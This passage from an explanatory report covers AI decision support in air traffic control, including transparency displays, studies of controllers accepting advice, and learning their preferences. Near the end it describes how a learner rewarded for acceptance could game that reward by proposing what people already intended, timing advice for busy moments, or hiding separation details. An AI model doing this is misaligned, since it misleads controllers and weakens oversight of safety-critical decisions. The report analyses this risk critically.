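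This is good evidence that critiquing is better than no help, but it doesn't establish that critiquing is better than a suggestion. Blood-bank work also suits critiquing unusually well, because there is normally a correct answer and laboratories agree on many of the rules for reaching it. In Case 4, by contrast, the pilots had good reasons for going either way around the storm, so a program that criticised the southern route for using 2 percent more fuel would mostly have repeated what they already knew.

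A comment would have helped the four sketchers who went south in Case 2. "A northern route arrives eight minutes earlier because of the wind" is short, easy to check and hard to think of without opening the right map. In Case 3, the same method could do harm. A program that relied on the forecast would warn a pilot on the western route of turbulence ahead and point out that an eastern route avoided it. Critiquing doesn't make the computer less brittle, but the pilot would receive the bad advice after studying the weather and drawing a reasonable plan.

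People can also adjust to critiquing software before it comments. Four professional designers of telephone interfaces who used such software anticipated its criticisms and took steps to avoid them. This is helpful if the criticisms are sound. But a dispatcher who avoids a route because the program always criticises it has in effect accepted a recommendation that no record would show.

### Newer evidence on when advice should come

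Two papers from 2026 show that people do change their minds when advice comes second, though by differing amounts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Researchers usually measure the influence of such advice as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A traffic manager who expects a delay of 10 minutes, sees a computer forecast of 20 and settles on 15 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. The pathology experts averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway toward the AI's advice. The advice had more influence under time pressure.

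Moving halfway can be reasonable, because averaging two equally accurate and independent estimates reduces the error. The effect of time pressure is harder to justify, because a deadline doesn't make the AI more accurate. This effect also suggests that making a first judgment gives less protection on a busy afternoon, when a traffic manager is most likely to receive many suggestions at once.

*First Impressions* (2026) examined AI summaries of user reviews. People agreed with a summary more when they saw it before the reviews. When they saw it afterward, they often didn't revise their judgement. This is reassuring if the summary is wrong, but late advice may also go unused when it is right. Neither this task nor the pathologists' resembles rerouting a flight, because a pathologist's slide doesn't change while they think and a shopper can read the reviews again.

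A closer comparison is *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 airline pilots chose where to land after a problem in simulated flight. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the software. The first recommended up to three airports when the emergency occurred. The second gave continuous support by highlighting limitations at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but it never recommended an airport. The third combined continuous support with recommendations in the emergency, and the fourth showed only the basic data.

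In the hardest scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the other Hamburg flights that would also head there. Pilots in all four groups had access to the airport data, and 31 of the 32 came up with options of their own. The recommendations still affected which airports they considered. Of the 16 pilots who had recommendations, 11 also considered the first few airports on the list, compared with 2 of the 16 whose list began with the nearest airports. At least three pilots fell back on the recommendation when none of their own options satisfied them, which resembles Case 3.

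The pilots may have been more independent of the AI than they would be at work, because the researchers told them to think beyond the display and warned them that the AI ignored anything missing from its table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots decided faster when this support included recommendations. The pilots already knew the surrounding airports when the emergency began, so they had a basis for judging the recommended ones.

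This differs from making people decide unaided before they see the advice, one of several techniques known as cognitive forcing. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies found these techniques effective but unpopular, and that people get no help while they are forming their decision. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zhang argues that recommendations can be useful but should come toward the end of the decision process. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) proposes that the computer supply evidence for and against the person's own judgment and leave the conclusion to them. The paper doesn't test this design, but it would suit Case 3, where the screen showed evidence against the western route but evidence against the eastern route was much less obvious.

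Flyways AI, the tool dispatchers use at Alaska Airlines, falls between the two orders. According to Aerospace America, it alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route. They accepted 32 percent of its suggestions in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. A dispatcher who already has a route in mind can compare the suggestion with it, but the alert may also end the search for alternatives early. The acceptance rate doesn't separate these effects, but a log of the routes each dispatcher tried before and after the alert could.

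### What planning first costs

The pilot experiment allows a rough estimate of when it is worth making people build their own route. Suppose the computer's suggestion is usually good, as in Case 2, and occasionally poor, as in Case 3. Sketching led 40 percent of pilots to lose eight minutes in the good case, an average of 3.2 minutes each. In the poor case, it cut the share who took the bad route from 40 percent to 10 percent. If *p* is the proportion of poor suggestions and *L* is the harm from following one, expressed in minutes of delay, then sketching is better when

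0.3 × *p* × *L* > 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

If one suggestion in five is poor, *L* must be more than about 43 minutes, and if one in twenty is poor, more than about 200. These thresholds are based on groups of ten and leave out the time spent drawing. Including that time would raise them. But they show why no single order suits every recommendation. Flying between two growing thunderstorms could easily be worse than a 200-minute delay, while missing a shortcut in clear weather never is.

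Critiquing should lower the thresholds, since the computer could point out the faster northern route after the pilot had drawn the southern one. But critiquing would still need time for a draft, a comment and perhaps a revision, and a comment is of little use once the pilot is following the instruction.

A system-wide plan is too large to draft by hand, but a traffic manager could draft the part that depends most on judgment. Before the plan appears, the manager could mark the airspace they would avoid if the storm grew, and the planner would flag every route that crosses it. This takes seconds and directs attention to the forecast, as drawing the turn did for the pilots who sketched a route in Case 1. Setting only a general limit on turbulence would be quicker, but in Case 1 the pilots who did that were just as likely to accept the computer's route as those who received it automatically.

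## What the display shows about a plan and its reasons

The operator has to judge a plan from what the display shows. Transparency is how far a display lets the operator see what the system is doing and why. A route on a map shows only where the aircraft will go. A display can also show the other aircraft that forced the route, the moves still open, the cost of a route the computer rejected, or the data that most influenced a learned decision. These additions help answer different questions, but an operator may get clear answers to all of them and still approve a bad plan.

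### The plan and the aircraft that constrain it

Drawing the plan takes no extra computation. From the drawing, the controller can see whether the path crosses anything they know about, but not why it bends. A display can highlight the other aircraft that caused the bend to explain it.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried both displays in Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers thought aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic in one sector.

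One program, Hawk, follows rules and chooses one clearance (an instruction to change heading or level) at a time. It marks an aircraft as relevant if it could lose separation with the aircraft Hawk is handling. The other program, Falcon, is an optimiser. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon searches for that aircraft's most efficient path and identifies which other aircraft are relevant to it. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those, and plans for the whole group together. If a new arrival conflicts with a second aircraft, and the second with a third, Falcon plans for all three, even if the first and third never come near each other. The display coloured the relevant aircraft, drew Falcon's plans as magenta lines and listed recent clearances in a corner.

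The highlighting helped controllers work out what had gone wrong. In one case, Hawk marked a slow aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it at 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by two to four nautical miles while a jet crosses a typical sector, so two aircraft that enter ten miles apart are still more than the required five apart when they leave. Without the highlighting, the controllers would have seen that Hawk was overcautious, but not that it was misjudging slow catch-ups.

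In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and the controllers could not see why. Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance, so it had no plan past that point to display. Falcon shows complete plans, but one controller said "it is a lot to interpret".

These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and they didn't compare the displays with a screen that lacked them. Hawk and Falcon differ in how they decide and in how much they draw on the screen, so Hawk may have been easier to read for either reason. The controllers only watched, and "errors" here means clearances the controllers considered poor. The researchers didn't plant mistakes to measure how many the controllers would miss.

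A designer can also make the reasons simpler by giving the program fewer choices. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a planner for airspace with fixed parallel lanes that chooses from a list of standard maneuvers, such as moving one aircraft to the next lane or changing its level. Before it issues a clearance, it simulates the result with different winds, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact. Each clearance is linked to its maneuver and the condition that triggers it, so a controller can trace the reason in familiar terms. The paper reports that early walkthroughs with British controllers suggest Mallard's behavior matches expert reasoning, though so far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios. The method also depends on lanes that much of today's airspace doesn't have.

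### The solution space

A solution-space display computes which headings, speeds or paths stay free of conflict and shades the rest, so the controller can see the available options. Highlighting the relevant aircraft shows only which aircraft are in the way.

Take two aircraft at the same level, both flying at 450 knots. One is flying east and is 30 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. The other is flying north and is 33 miles from it. If Δ**p** is the second aircraft's position relative to the first and Δ**v** its relative velocity, then

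time to closest approach = −(Δ**v** · Δ**p**) / |Δ**v**|²

distance at closest approach = |Δ**v** × Δ**p**| / |Δ**v**|

In this example, the two aircraft come within 2.1 miles of each other after 4.2 minutes, well inside the five-mile minimum. Repeating the calculation for other headings of the eastbound aircraft shows a conflict at every heading from about 7 degrees left of its present course to about 18 degrees right. The display shades that range, so the controller can see that a 10-degree left turn avoids the conflict and a 10-degree right turn doesn't. If a computer recommended the right turn, the controller could reject it without knowing how the program works.

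Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, compare three displays of this kind:

| Display | What it shades | What the controller can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Solution Space Diagram | Headings and speeds that lead to a conflict | Which heading or speed would be safe now |
| Highly Interactive Problem Solver | Zones on the map where a conflict would occur | Where on a path the conflict lies |
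| Travel Space Representation | Places where an extra waypoint would cause a conflict | Which points a detour could pass through |

In 2024, the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of northwestern Europe, introduced a display based on the first idea, the Lateral Obstacle & Resolution Display. Zou and colleagues write that experiments have shown that solution-space displays support controllers effectively, but that they don't necessarily make traffic more efficient. For instance, the Travel Space Representation allows only one extra waypoint, which may not be enough to pass several aircraft.

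### A planner that searches the same space

Zou and colleagues therefore turned the display into a planner. It divides the sector into a grid, normally with five-mile cells, and builds a route leg by leg:

1. From the aircraft's position, it keeps the cells that the aircraft can pass through without arriving more than 300 seconds late. They form an ellipse around the direct route.
2. It removes cells less than 10 miles away and cells that would require a turn of more than 60 degrees.
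3. It removes cells that the aircraft can't reach in a straight line without entering closed airspace or coming too close to another aircraft.
4. From all the cells found so far, it picks the one with the lowest *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the flying time to that cell and *h* is the direct flying time from there to the exit. It then repeats the steps from that cell until it reaches the exit.

The last step is a standard search method called A* ("A star"). The display can show the ellipse, the cells the planner explored, the branches it tried and the conflict zones in red. Pointing at a red zone shows which aircraft causes it, so a controller can see why the route doesn't go straight ahead.

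The researchers tested the planner on simulated traffic in a sector above the Netherlands, with 2 to 20 aircraft at one level and 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. With five-mile cells and up to five extra waypoints, the planner found a safe route for 99.67 percent of aircraft when it used the most accurate method of detecting conflicts. With a second method, based on the red zones, it found one for 98.52 percent, and the faster version of this method took 3.69 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a controller could try changes and see the new route without a noticeable wait. With a third method, which checks whether two aircraft occupy the same cell at the same time, the planner found a route for 91.58 percent, falling to about 80 percent with 20 aircraft.

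The planner assumes constant speed and a single level, and it accounts for uncertainty about the aircraft's path with an added safety margin. It can also miss a route that exists. The faster version stores only the quickest way into each cell, which may leave the aircraft pointing the wrong way for the next leg. So if the screen shows no route, the controller can't conclude that none exists. Zou and colleagues expect the red zones to make the planner easier to understand, but they haven't tested this with users.

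The planner also handles aircraft one at a time and treats the routes of those already planned as fixed. A red zone therefore means that the way is blocked unless somebody moves the other aircraft. In a system-wide plan, moving them may be the best solution. Falcon considers this option, but its plans are harder to read than a solution space, partly because a solution space holds everything except one aircraft constant.

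### Comparison with a rejected route

Controllers often have an alternative route in mind and want to know why the computer didn't choose it. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, built a display that lets the user click on any point the planner explored. It then shows a route through that point and how much longer it is than the chosen one. In their example, a detour through the same point added 1.22 percent to the route's length with one planner and 3.13 percent with another.

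After the click, the program takes the path it had already found to that point and adds an estimate for the rest of the way, without running a new search. If something blocks the second part, the real detour is longer than the display shows. Zou and Borst also describe an approach by other researchers that works backward, finding the smallest change to the map that would make the user's preferred route the best one. For the pilots who considered flying between two storms over Texas, this could have been how far the storms would have to grow before the western route became better, which would have drawn attention to the forecast.

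In a system-wide plan, the comparison has to include other flights. For flight A in the three-flight example, a useful line would be "If A keeps its route, A saves 6 minutes and C loses 15." A planner that learns from difference rewards already makes the same kind of comparison when it computes the score without A's detour, so it could supply much of this information with little extra computation.

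### Whether more detail improves understanding

The click is part of a scheme with six levels of transparency. Level 0 shows only the final path. Level 1 adds the limits the path must stay within, and level 2 adds the grid or the sampled points that the planner uses. Level 3 shows which points the planner explored and makes them clickable. Level 4 shows the whole tree of routes it tried, and level 5 replays the search step by step.

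Zou and Borst tested levels 1 to 5 on 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no detailed knowledge of path planning. Each participant studied either Theta*, a planner that searches a grid in a fixed way, or Informed RRT*, which tries random points. Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the path changed. At every level, they answered the same eight questions about how the planner worked and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

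| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Theta*: correct answers | 32% | 54% |
| Theta*: confidence | 58.5 | 75.2 |
| Informed RRT*: correct answers | 47% | 63% |
| Informed RRT*: confidence | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Participants gave more correct answers as the display showed more detail, but they also became more confident in their wrong ones. Some of the added detail misled them. Theta* searches points, but the display drew them as squares, and several participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one when shown more detail. Even with all the detail visible, participants studying Theta* got nearly half the answers wrong.

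Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times while continuing to experiment. A group that stayed at level 1 for the whole session would have shown how much people learn from practice alone.

*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* reports a similar improvement in a task closer to a controller's. Ten participants used a rerouting display that also showed the limits guiding an experimental planner. When the display was more transparent, they understood the planner's decisions better and felt that they did. Showing the system's goal first and then adding physical detail worked better than the reverse order.

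Full detail can take a long time to compute. On one set of maps, extracting the complete search history from A* added an average of 69 times the original planning time. Zou and Borst recommend saving only the necessary data during the search, which added at most about a quarter to the planning time, and reconstructing the rest afterward.

People at work may not want that much detail. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), controllers and drone experts assessed 20 kinds of information for supervising automated drone routes. They preferred information about the traffic during normal operation, and found the planner's inner workings more valuable when it failed to find a route. In a separate experiment with time pressure, the most useful item was the closest point of approach between a drone and a crewed aircraft. Operators looked for changed constraints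 and details of the search mainly after a failure, when they had to work out a route themselves. A display could therefore hide the search history until the planner fails or the operator asks for it.

### The features behind a learned decision

A search planner records the routes it tries, and a display can show them. A neural network keeps no such record, so designers instead estimate which inputs most affected its output.

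Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the aircraft could turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or continue straight. The network estimated each action's value, again called *Q*, and chose the highest. The researchers then computed a saliency map:

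saliency = ∂*Q*_max / ∂*s*

The display has one bar for each input *s*, such as the aircraft's position or heading. The bar shows how much the highest *Q* value would change if that input changed slightly. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the tallest. Later, the distance to the target became more important.

The pattern looks sensible, but it doesn't explain why the aircraft turned left instead of right. Suppose the *Q* value is 50 − 2*d* for left and 49 − 2*d* for right, where *d* is the distance to the target. Distance gets a tall bar because each mile changes the estimate by two, but the value for left is one point higher at any distance. To explain the choice, the display would have to show what affects the difference between the two estimates.

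The no-fly zone also stayed in the same place in this experiment, so the network couldn't learn the effect of moving it. A tall bar for the zone's position therefore doesn't show that the aircraft would avoid a zone elsewhere. No controllers took part, and Mehmeti and colleagues present the work as a first step.

### TAPAS and learned delay decisions

TAPAS, a European research project, tested explanations of decisions made by machine learning with people who work in air traffic management. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes the trials. Part of the project dealt with flow management on the day before the flights.

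The program treated each flight as a learning agent. At every ten-minute step of a simulated day, a flight could add up to ten minutes to its own ground delay, until the total reached a maximum. The flights used a deep Q-network trained on Spanish traffic from 2019. The no-fly-zone experiment used the same general type of network. The aim was to clear all the overloaded sectors at once, whereas staff normally work on one at a time.

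To explain the delays, the project trained a second model, a decision tree, to imitate the network. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. For example, the first test might be whether the flight is heading for an overloaded sector, and the next might be how much delay it already has. For each decision, the display listed the factors in favor of it and those that would have favored an alternative. A second screen let staff compare whole scenarios and go through the solution step by step.

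Because the tree only imitates the network, it can give the wrong reason for a decision. If the tree's decisions matched the network's 95 percent of the time (an invented figure), they would differ for about ten of 200 delayed flights. Even when the decisions match, the reasons may differ. Zou and Borst mention this concern about simplified models that stand in for complex ones in general, and note that some researchers prefer models that people can inspect directly when the stakes are high.

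Flow staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service, used the system for three days, the first for training. The test traffic came from the busiest days of 2019 around Madrid. The staff found the tools useful and the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to get to. They also said there was too much information. A 24-hour day has 144 ten-minute steps, and they didn't expect to look at individual steps during normal work. They thought this detail would be more useful for training and certification.

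The system explained each flight, but the staff wanted to see the effect on each sector. They also asked for totals, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They could only accept or reject a solution as a whole, because the measures in different sectors depended on one another. They didn't object to the system-wide approach, provided that the program followed fair rules and did not favor particular airlines or countries.

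The staff thought that a system that acted by itself while people monitored it would need to give few explanations. They wanted it to work well and expected to develop trust by using it. They already relied on CASA, a EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays automatically. They didn't know how CASA reached its results, but they trusted it because it solved the problem.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European body that funded TAPAS, says the flow-management trial helped confirm that explainability is a key element in developing trust. The staff's comments only partly support this. They used some of the explanations, but the system they already trusted had none. Both views could be right if explanations matter most while a system is new, but a three-day trial is too short to test that.

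Controllers have less time and deal with more immediate danger. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TAPAS* concludes that they need a deeper understanding of a solution than people whose work is not safety-critical. For them, the project left out the imitation model and showed the operational facts: which aircraft were in conflict, when and where they would be closest, how severe the conflict was, and a ranked list of possible clearances. The project first put this information on a separate screen and later moved it onto the radar display. The experts found this very useful because a controller should not have to look away from the traffic.

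### Understanding a plan and knowing that it is wrong

Developers often justify explanations as a way for people to check the system. Checking can involve three separate abilities: understanding how the system works, predicting what it will do in a new situation, and recognising when its current answer is wrong. Zou and Borst mainly measured understanding. They touched on prediction by asking whether the planner would always find the same path in the same situation, but didn't ask anyone to judge whether a particular path was a mistake. To test prediction properly, researchers could show controllers new traffic and ask them to sketch the planner's route before it appeared.

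People can recognise a bad decision without understanding it. When Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that no longer needed them, the controllers thought this was wrong from their knowledge of good control, but they couldn't tell why Hawk was doing it. Conversely, a pilot in the Texas case could understand the planner's rule, predict its route between the storms, and still not notice that the gap might close.

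The three-flight example shows why explanations may not reveal such errors. Suppose again that the forecast is out of date and flight A's detour achieves nothing. Here is what each kind of display could show:

| Display | What it would show about flight A |
|---|---|
| The plan | A detour that costs 6 minutes |
| The constraining aircraft | Flights B and C, due in the same sector |
| The solution space | A's original route shaded, because the sector has room for only two flights |
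| The comparison | A 15-minute wait for C if A keeps its route |
| The learned features | Sector capacity as a strong influence |

All five displays accurately describe the computation, but none shows that the storm has gone. They rely on the same outdated capacity figure as the plan, so the plan looks justified. The traffic manager needs to see where that figure came from. A line such as "Capacity 2, from the 13:00 storm forecast", next to the current radar picture, would let them notice the problem in seconds, without knowing how the planner works.

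A display is better at exposing a planner's bad calculation when it does its own calculation independently. If a planner recommends a heading that leads to a conflict, a separate solution-space program will shade that heading, as long as it has the correct positions and routes. One mistake can affect both the recommendation and the display if the planner also supplies the shading. A later section describes an experiment on how well controllers detect faulty advice with a solution-space display.

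## Why controllers accept or refuse a recommendation

A controller can understand a recommendation, see nothing unsafe in it and still refuse it because they would have solved the problem differently. Researchers use the term strategic conformance for the match between a recommendation and how the controller would solve the problem. If poor matches cause most refusals, designers could reduce refusals by having the computer imitate the controller, though that would not necessarily make the advice better.

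Software from the European project ERASMUS changed aircraft speeds without asking controllers, more than 15 minutes before a possible conflict and by amounts too small for them to notice. *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, by Westin, Hilburn and Borst, reports that this cut unresolved conflicts by up to 80 percent, and that half of the controllers questioned whether they needed access to the underlying logic. Controllers can't refuse a change they don't notice, so ERASMUS provides little evidence about acceptance. MUFASA, the project that Westin and his colleagues were then starting, instead gave controllers advice on a task they also do themselves.

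### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Earlier tools such as CORA, a EUROCONTROL prototype, could never be guaranteed to produce the same solution as a particular controller. A controller who refused a solution could be reacting to a poor imitation or to being advised at all. MUFASA removed this ambiguity by using recorded human solutions instead of computer-generated ones. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) reports the experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes it in detail.

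Sixteen experienced controllers first worked without advice in two-minute runs at four times normal speed. Each run contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, with other traffic around them. All aircraft stayed at one level, so the controllers could change only headings and speeds. They had a solution-space display to help them. There were four different conflicts, and each appeared four times, disguised by rotating the map and renaming the exit points.

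After a two-week break, the same controllers worked on the conflicts again, this time with what they believed was a computer's advice. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution. The other half repeated a colleague's solution, which was also safe but moved a different aircraft or used a different kind or direction of manoeuvre. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and afterward they said they hadn't recognised any of their own solutions.

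| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The difference in acceptance is statistically significant (p = 0.005). Controllers refused 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8 percent) according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, or 64 (25 percent) according to the thesis. The thesis also describes 16 assisted runs per controller, which would give only 128 such replays, so perhaps each controller went through the set twice.

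Controllers refused about 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions, but they also refused about 25 percent of their own. Even an exact imitation of a controller's own solutions would therefore have been refused about a quarter of the time. A poor match with the controller's own solution accounts for the other 18 percentage points or so, less than half of the refusals of colleagues' solutions.

Traffic had almost as large an effect as matching. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers evaluated the advice less fully under time pressure. Pathology experts in a 2026 experiment also gave AI advice more weight when they were short of time. But the busy and quiet scenarios contained different conflicts, and in the two busy scenarios controllers agreed most about which aircraft should pass first. Controllers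 may therefore have accepted some of the extra advice because those conflicts had more obvious solutions.

### Three explanations for refusing one's own solution

The follow-up project tested whether controllers are inconsistent over time, whether they distrust the source of the advice, and whether the display affects whether they accept it. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, reports new simulations with nine trainees and five experienced controllers, all Swedish. All 14 took the consistency test. The experienced controllers then took the test on the source of the advice, and the trainees took the one on the display.

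Westin also measured consistency using the MUFASA recordings, in which each controller had solved each conflict four times. He counted a controller as consistent if at least three of the four solutions followed the same pattern. The result depended heavily on how precisely he defined the pattern. In the second conflict, the 16 controllers produced 32 different solutions in 63 recorded attempts, and only one controller was consistent down to the direction of the turn or speed change. Controllers were more consistent about which aircraft passed ahead of the other. On that measure, 15 of the 16 were consistent in the first conflict, seven in the second, 13 in the third and all 16 in the fourth.

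Making the same choice at least three times out of four is a weak test of consistency when there are only two options, because a controller who tossed a coin each time would pass it 62.5 percent of the time. The results for the first and fourth conflicts are well above that, but nearly everyone sent the same aircraft first in those conflicts, so the results show a shared solution and are little evidence of personal styles. In the new simulations, which used a single right-angle conflict, 11 of the 14 participants were consistent in whether they sent the aircraft they moved behind or in front of the other, compared with about nine expected by chance.

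Controllers' inconsistency could account for all the refusals in MUFASA. If controllers always accept the solution they would have chosen at that moment, and accept any other solution as often as they accepted a colleague's, then a 75 percent acceptance rate would mean that the replayed solution matched their current preference only 42 percent of the time. That is believable, because they seldom repeated a solution in detail.

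To test whether the source of advice mattered, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from another controller and some from automation, although all came from the same set of recorded solutions. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, which left almost no refusals to compare. In questionnaires, they slightly favoured the human source and thought its solutions were more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

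Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant explained that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. All the advice was safe, so accepting it did no harm in this experiment, but the 95 percent acceptance rate overstated how much the controllers agreed with it.

The nine trainees used two versions of the solution-space display. One showed the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version showed every combination of heading and speed, which made it easier to see which other aircraft was in the way. The trainees said the fuller display helped them understand the advice but was more cluttered. They accepted 72.2 percent of the advice with each display.

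These trainees accepted 14 of the 18 recommendations that matched their own style (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7 percent). Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, report that the effect of conformance was not significant. With so few trials, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The matching may also have been imperfect, because the researchers had recorded the trainees' solutions only with the simpler display. The fuller display seemed to encourage changes of speed, so trainees may have preferred different solutions when using it.

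Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations. The test of the source had too few refusals to be informative, and the display changed opinions more than decisions.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

MUFASA could only replay a controller's own solutions to conflicts they had already solved. A working system would have to predict how they would solve new ones. The MAHALO project tried to build such a system with machine learning and tested it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, most of whom had more than a decade of experience. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyzes data from 32 of the 34.

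In MAHALO, each controller first solved six different conflicts six times each, 36 in total. A neural network then learned to match pictures of the solution-space display to the controllers' actions, such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees right". In an earlier study with 12 novices, networks trained on one person predicted that person's choices better than networks trained on the whole group, and they worked best for people who were consistent. In MAHALO, there was enough data to train the group network, but 36 solutions per controller were too few to train a reliable personal one. The researchers instead worked out each controller's usual solution from the recordings, so the personalised advice in the experiment came from their analysis, not from a trained network.

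Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and advised on conflicts. Its advice followed the controller's own pattern, the group's, or an optimised solution that took no account of anyone's preferences. The advice appeared as a plain line, as a line with the solution-space display, or as a line with both the display and a text explanation of the separation it aimed for. Controllers could accept or modify the advice, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

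| Trial | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | No clear favorite; it depended on the display |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the plain line rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personalised advice was, although the personalised advice was built to match them. The personalised advice was based on only six examples per conflict, and most controllers' solutions varied across those examples. It may have matched the controller's choice of aircraft and turn direction but missed what the controller cared about.

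Westin and colleagues think the missing element was separation. The minimum is five miles, but some controllers prefer a larger margin than others. In the first Italian conflict, controllers changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. When the researchers divided controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice, those who were closer tended to respond more favourably. This comparison involved 84 tests, covering seven measures, four trials and three displays. Eleven were significant, including one in the opposite direction, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Separation is therefore a plausible preference to personalise, but a new experiment should test it directly.

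Giving controllers more information did not raise acceptance overall and sometimes seemed to lower it. Controllers whose usual separation differed from the advised one tended to change the advice more when the display explained the aim of the advice. This may mean the display was working properly, because it let them see a difference they cared about.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the results into 20 guidelines. One is that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system, which fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones. They also conclude that transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. But controllers make the final decision because the system may be wrong, so they need some way to tell when it is.

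### Learning from choices and refusals

A simple learner can represent a controller's preferences as a score for each option, for example

score = *a* × (minutes of delay) + *b* × (miles of separation)

If the controller chooses option Y over option X, Y probably has the higher score. A common model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

chance of choosing Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of Y − score of X)))

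After each choice, the learner adjusts *a* and *b* so that the choice it has just seen becomes more likely:

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × (the feature's value in the chosen option − its value in the other)

Here *p* is the probability that the model had given to the actual choice, so a surprising choice causes a larger adjustment.

Suppose the learner starts with *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, so it predicts the controller's choices from delay alone. It recommends X, with one minute of delay and six miles of separation. The controller changes it to Y, with two minutes and nine miles. The update moves *a* to about −0.93 and *b* to about 0.22, which raises the predicted chance of Y in the same situation from 27 to 43 percent. A second edit like this would make Y the recommendation.

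The update also lowers the estimate of how much this controller minds delay, although they may mind it as much as before and want more separation. Distinguishing these possibilities requires data from choices in which delay and separation vary independently.

A refusal on its own is less informative than an edit because it doesn't show which option the controller would have preferred. The controller may have objected to the route or had no time to read the suggestion, and when only some facilities take part, others never respond at all. A system that learns controllers' preferences will get them wrong if it treats all of these cases as dislike of the suggested route. Refusals are more useful if controllers can give a reason with one click, or if the system records what they do next.

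### What a learner does when acceptance is the reward

Predicting whether a controller will accept a recommendation is useful because planning software has to account for which parts of its plan will go ahead. Problems arise when a learning system is rewarded for acceptance itself. The figures in the following table are invented, except for the net saving of nine minutes from flight A's detour, which comes from the earlier three-flight example.

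| Recommendation | Chance of acceptance | Minutes saved across all flights if accepted | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person was about to do anyway | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| A small shortcut | 0.90 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Flight A's detour | 0.40 | 9 | 3.6 |

A learner rewarded for acceptance would rank these from top to bottom, and one rewarded for the expected saving would rank them in the opposite order. The first learner would have an acceptance rate of 98 percent while contributing nothing. It would also stop recommending detours like A's, so it would get no further evidence about when people accept them.

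Such a learner could raise acceptance without improving the advice. If it controlled the timing, the MUFASA results suggest it might learn to send recommendations when controllers were busiest. If it controlled the display, it might learn from controllers like those in MAHALO to omit the intended separation. Nobody would have to program either tactic, because both would increase the learner's reward.

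A difference reward gives no credit for recommending what people already intended to do, but it is hard to calculate in live operation. Acceptance is much easier to measure, so developers will be tempted to use it as the reward instead.

A model that learns from people's past choices also preserves their habits. Dispatchers overloaded two sectors between Los Angeles and Dallas/Fort Worth by choosing the same shorter route. A model trained on those choices would have recommended that route to all of them, and they would probably have accepted it. A system-wide plan is partly meant to change decisions that are sensible for each flight but bad in combination.

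### The case for matching the controller

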